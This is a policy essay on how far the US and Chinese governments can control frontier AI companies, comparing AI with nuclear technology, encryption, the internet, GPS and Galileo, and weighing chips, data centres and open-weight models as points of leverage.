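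Vermeer's account of the internet adds a case in which the US government gave up control on purpose. It paid for the early research, and in 1995 it handed the main network to private companies. When officials later asked the engineers who set internet standards to make lawful interception easier, the engineers refused. Vermeer connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while it is new and nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change once the harm is clear. The "law in time" column measures one side of that problem. Officials who had power early often had it by luck, as Britain did with a 1904 law written for wireless telegraphy.

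Genetic engineering shows what persuasion can and cannot achieve without a chokepoint. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference of about 140 people at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in 1975. By 2018 the field was larger and richer, and a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes despite public warnings and his own government's rules. Vermeer reasonably doubts that a similar pause would work for AI without agreement on the dangers.

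He suggests nuclear-style rules if AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on things officials can monitor, and much more caution about regulating it if it is dangerous but cheap. Both descriptions now fit, because training a leading model resembles nuclear technology, while copying a published one is closer to encryption.

### Why nuclear technology was different

Nuclear technology would get a yes in almost every column of the table. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need, before any private nuclear industry existed. The government was also the only customer for weapons.

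Even so, the American monopoly lasted only until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Controls on materials did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but by Vermeer's count ten countries have ever had them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, helps people avoid repeating failed policies and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One failed policy was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. According to one work in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed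 to preserve the American lead. China might see an American plan for AI the same way.

Her argument is sound for generating ideas, but the differences between the cases matter a great deal when predicting what a government can do. A country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, whereas one that steals model weights has the finished product.

### The 28% estimate

By one estimate, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 important innovations made between 1886 and 2023, or 28%. The innovations include the computer and the first synthetic virus, and the counts are fractional because some innovations had several makers. The estimate was meant to help forecast whether the government would control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most mental work.

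The answer depends on how "control" is defined. Here it means that the government could make at least half the important decisions about development and use just before the innovation first succeeded.

| What counts as government control | Innovations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government employees finished the work themselves | 6.0 | 22% |
| The government could make at least half the main decisions (the original estimate) | 7.7 | 28% |
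| The original, plus the aeroplane and the decoding of the human genome | 9.7 | 35% |

The stricter rule excludes innovations that contractors completed. The looser rule counts government control at any important stage, which addresses a fair objection that the original list records no such control over the aeroplane or the genome. The Wright brothers worked without the government, but aircraft makers such as Boeing and Lockheed worked for it during the Second World War. The federal government also started the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. Other cases might also qualify under the looser rule, so 35% is a minimum.

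The percentages are very imprecise because there are so few cases. If the list were a random sample, which it isn't, the 28% figure would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 47%. The share was 35% for innovations made during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% for the rest. It was 38% for projects that would cost over a billion dollars today and 24% for cheaper ones. Both gaps make sense, but each is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily explain them.

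A more basic problem with applying the number to AI companies is that the list includes the atomic bomb, which the government paid for from the start. Counting only technologies that private investors were already building would probably lower the rate. Yet under a very loose definition of control, such as being able to take a product off the market for a few weeks, the US government already controlled some frontier AI in June 2026. A forecast of "government control" means little until the forecaster says which kinds of control it covers.

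### Three views of where AI companies are heading

Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that governments have asserted authority over every technology with military and civilian uses that seriously affected state power. He cites nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and sees the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as the same process. In his view, a supplier cannot expect to set the terms on which a state uses a strategic technology.

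Grogan's claim is limited to national security uses, and it depends heavily on that restriction. The US government runs classified networks separate from the public internet, but this gives it no control over what everyone else does online. Cryptography fits his claim even less well, since officials had lost most of their control over private encryption by 2000. If Grogan means only that states control their own secret systems, he is right, but that is little evidence of their power over the companies.

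He also argues, more surprisingly, that open-weight models suit governments best. A military that holds a copy of the weights can use the model however it likes, and no supplier can change the terms or withdraw it. That would have spared the Pentagon its dispute with Anthropic. But everybody else can hold a copy too, so a government that relies on open weights gives up the power to deny AI to others.

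The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization has already begun in the United States. It predicts that officials will first use reports and tests to learn what companies are building, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the companies into classified work and give them priority for chips and power. Officials would seize companies outright only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. A dangerous new ability, a training run that officials discovered too late, military dependence on AI or a Chinese breakthrough could each speed up this process.

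The events of 2026 fit the article's predicted direction better than its predicted sequence of stages. Biden's reporting requirement, the clearest example of the first stage, lapsed in January 2025, and the government had not replaced it when it restricted a model's release 17 months later. Officials also lifted those restrictions within three weeks. The article's suggestion that cloud companies may come to act as regulators is more persuasive, because a warning from Amazon helped prompt the export order.

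"Soft nationalization" can also describe almost any regulation. Drug companies need permission to sell a new medicine and banks admit government inspectors, but few people would call either industry nationalized. The label fits better when a government can direct a company's own resources. In June Anthropic promised staff and computing power for official testing, which goes somewhat beyond ordinary regulation but is still far from letting officials decide what the company builds.

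Four days before the export order, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, argued against both kinds of nationalization. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, and Trump officials had reportedly discussed taking shares or a cut of the profits. Thierer objects that officials would then choose which firms and technical ideas to support, which he argues competition does better. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

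The earlier cases give Thierer some strong evidence. France backed two cloud companies and missed the one that succeeded, and the American radio commission mostly protected large broadcasters from newcomers. Comsat is a good counterexample, because it was under close government supervision when it rejected AT&T's satellite design and bought a better one. Thierer's argument is also about running an industry, so it has less force against a narrow power to stop the sale of a model that can break into hospital computer systems, if officials must publish their reasons and a court can check them.

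### Chips, data centres and hosted models

Chips are an unusual chokepoint for AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculates that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By contrast, each item on the international control list for equipment with nuclear and civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes that governments let a company accumulate advanced chips only if it accepts safety rules.

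But part of that chokepoint lies outside the United States. American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so Washington needs allies to cooperate, as it did when Western countries jointly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Restricting new chips also doesn't affect those that companies already have. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less useful if better methods let developers use far less computing power.

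Data centres give officials a physical site to inspect. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A building like that is hard to hide, even if officials can't easily identify the work inside. In this respect AI resembles the telephone network, whose switches stood in known buildings when Congress required wiretap access in 1994. Woodward and Rogoyski also report that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

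High capital needs help a government by keeping the number of leading AI developers small, so officials know which companies to deal with. But they also reduce its leverage. Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025, so those companies do not need public money, and the government buys too little to replace their other customers. AT&T, by contrast, needed a government rocket to reach orbit in 1962.

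The cost barrier also applies only to the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that training costs at the frontier have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching today's newest models in two years would take an eighth of the computing, before counting any improvement in chips. A government that controls only the most expensive training runs therefore controls each new ability for a limited time.

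Most customers use the leading American models over the internet, which probably gives officials their greatest advantage. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the company can cut off all its customers within hours, as Anthropic did in June. In this respect the models are much more like Starlink than like the encryption programs people carried abroad on floppy disks.

Scored like the older attempts, control over hosted American models would get a "yes" for the chokepoint and a "no" for government purchases. It would get a "partly" for the other three features, because export law exists but no court has tested this use of it, foreign models are somewhat weaker, and officials often disagree. In the table, the CLOUD Act and the Navy's move against the alternator sale match these scores equally closely, though the CLOUD Act had more agreement behind it and the Navy's move had no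 law behind it. The CLOUD Act made companies hand over data they already held, and the Navy persuaded General Electric not to sell, but neither required a company to build anything. These matches suggest that the government can probably get a developer to withhold a model or show it to testers, but they give much less reason to think it can make one develop something against its will.

### Open weights as a way out

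For open-weight models the scores fall to four nos and one "partly", the same as for the Clipper chip. Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and an American rule cannot stop a Brazilian hospital from running a copy it has already downloaded.

The parallel with encryption is imperfect because the models are so large. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and running it at a useful speed takes many expensive chips. A student could run Pretty Good Privacy on a home computer but would need a data centre to run Kimi K3. Controlling chips therefore still gives governments some power over who can run a model after it is published. That power is limited, since Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a small country could run such models for its own government for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

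Open models are also not yet full substitutes. In the government testers' simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. An encryption customer in 1996 could buy a foreign product with keys as long as any American one, though perhaps not one that worked as smoothly. A bank choosing an AI to find flaws in its software today would give up some capability by choosing Kimi. How long this gap lasts matters more to American power than anything in the export regulations.

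In July 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A letter on behalf of 179 technology founders and companies argued for continued access, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open models as necessary for security. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. They may well believe open models are dangerous, but they also sell closed models, which would face less competition under the restrictions. A ban would bind American companies first, and foreign users could keep using the Chinese models, much as foreign satellite makers carried on after 1999.

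### GPS and Galileo

A country can also escape dependence by building its own system, as Europe did with satellite navigation. The US government owns the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski see a close parallel with AI because even allies would not rely on American assurances. They think the problem is worse for AI because the suppliers are private firms that also answer to shareholders.

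European governments feared being cut off, but they also wanted contracts for their own space companies and some independence for its own sake. They approved Galileo's development in 2002 despite American objections, including a Pentagon letter to European defence ministers in December 2001. Galileo opened its first public services in December 2016.

AI changes a great deal in fourteen years. A navigation system also stays useful for decades once built, whereas a country that matched the best AI model this year would have to spend even more to match next year's. Woodward and Rogoyski found no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to matching the best models. A general move to open-weight models trained by others is therefore much more likely than an AI version of Galileo.

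Galileo did not drive GPS out of the market. Most new phones use both, and American companies kept their customers while the US government lost some of its power to cut others off from satellite navigation. Something similar could happen with AI if foreign firms keep buying American models but hold a Chinese or European one in reserve. The shift would not appear in sales figures, but the next US order restricting exports would do less damage than the last one.

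### How China steers its AI firms

Chinese officials rarely need to improvise by sending letters because they had most of their powers before the AI companies grew large. Companies must register their models, follow data rules and undergo security reviews, according to the Cairo Review. The government can also guide them informally through Communist Party channels, through purchases by state-owned enterprises and by deciding who gets computing power. On the features in the table, the Chinese case looks most like British broadcasting in the 1920s, where the law came first and officials broadly agreed.

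The Chinese state does not own the country's leading AI developers, and according to an article in the Cairo Review it has good reason not to, since a takeover could drive away the best researchers and slow the work. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy, and the government has been telling state-owned enterprises to build computing centres that private firms can use. According to the article, Beijing would consider seizing a company only in exceptional circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan or an essential developer's refusal to cooperate, and even then would first try tighter licences and direct instructions.

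China is probably the strongest example of a government steering frontier AI without ownership, but it is hard to say how strong. Chinese companies seldom fight the government in public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is obeying or would have done the same thing anyway. Much of the Cairo Review's evidence also comes from official plans, which describe what the government intends.

China cannot fully control open-weight models either. Publishing them has won Chinese companies users around the world, and Beijing has so far allowed it. Beijing could forbid the next release, as Woodward and Rogoyski warn countries that use Chinese models as insurance against Washington. But it could not recall the models people have already downloaded, even if somebody used one to attack China.
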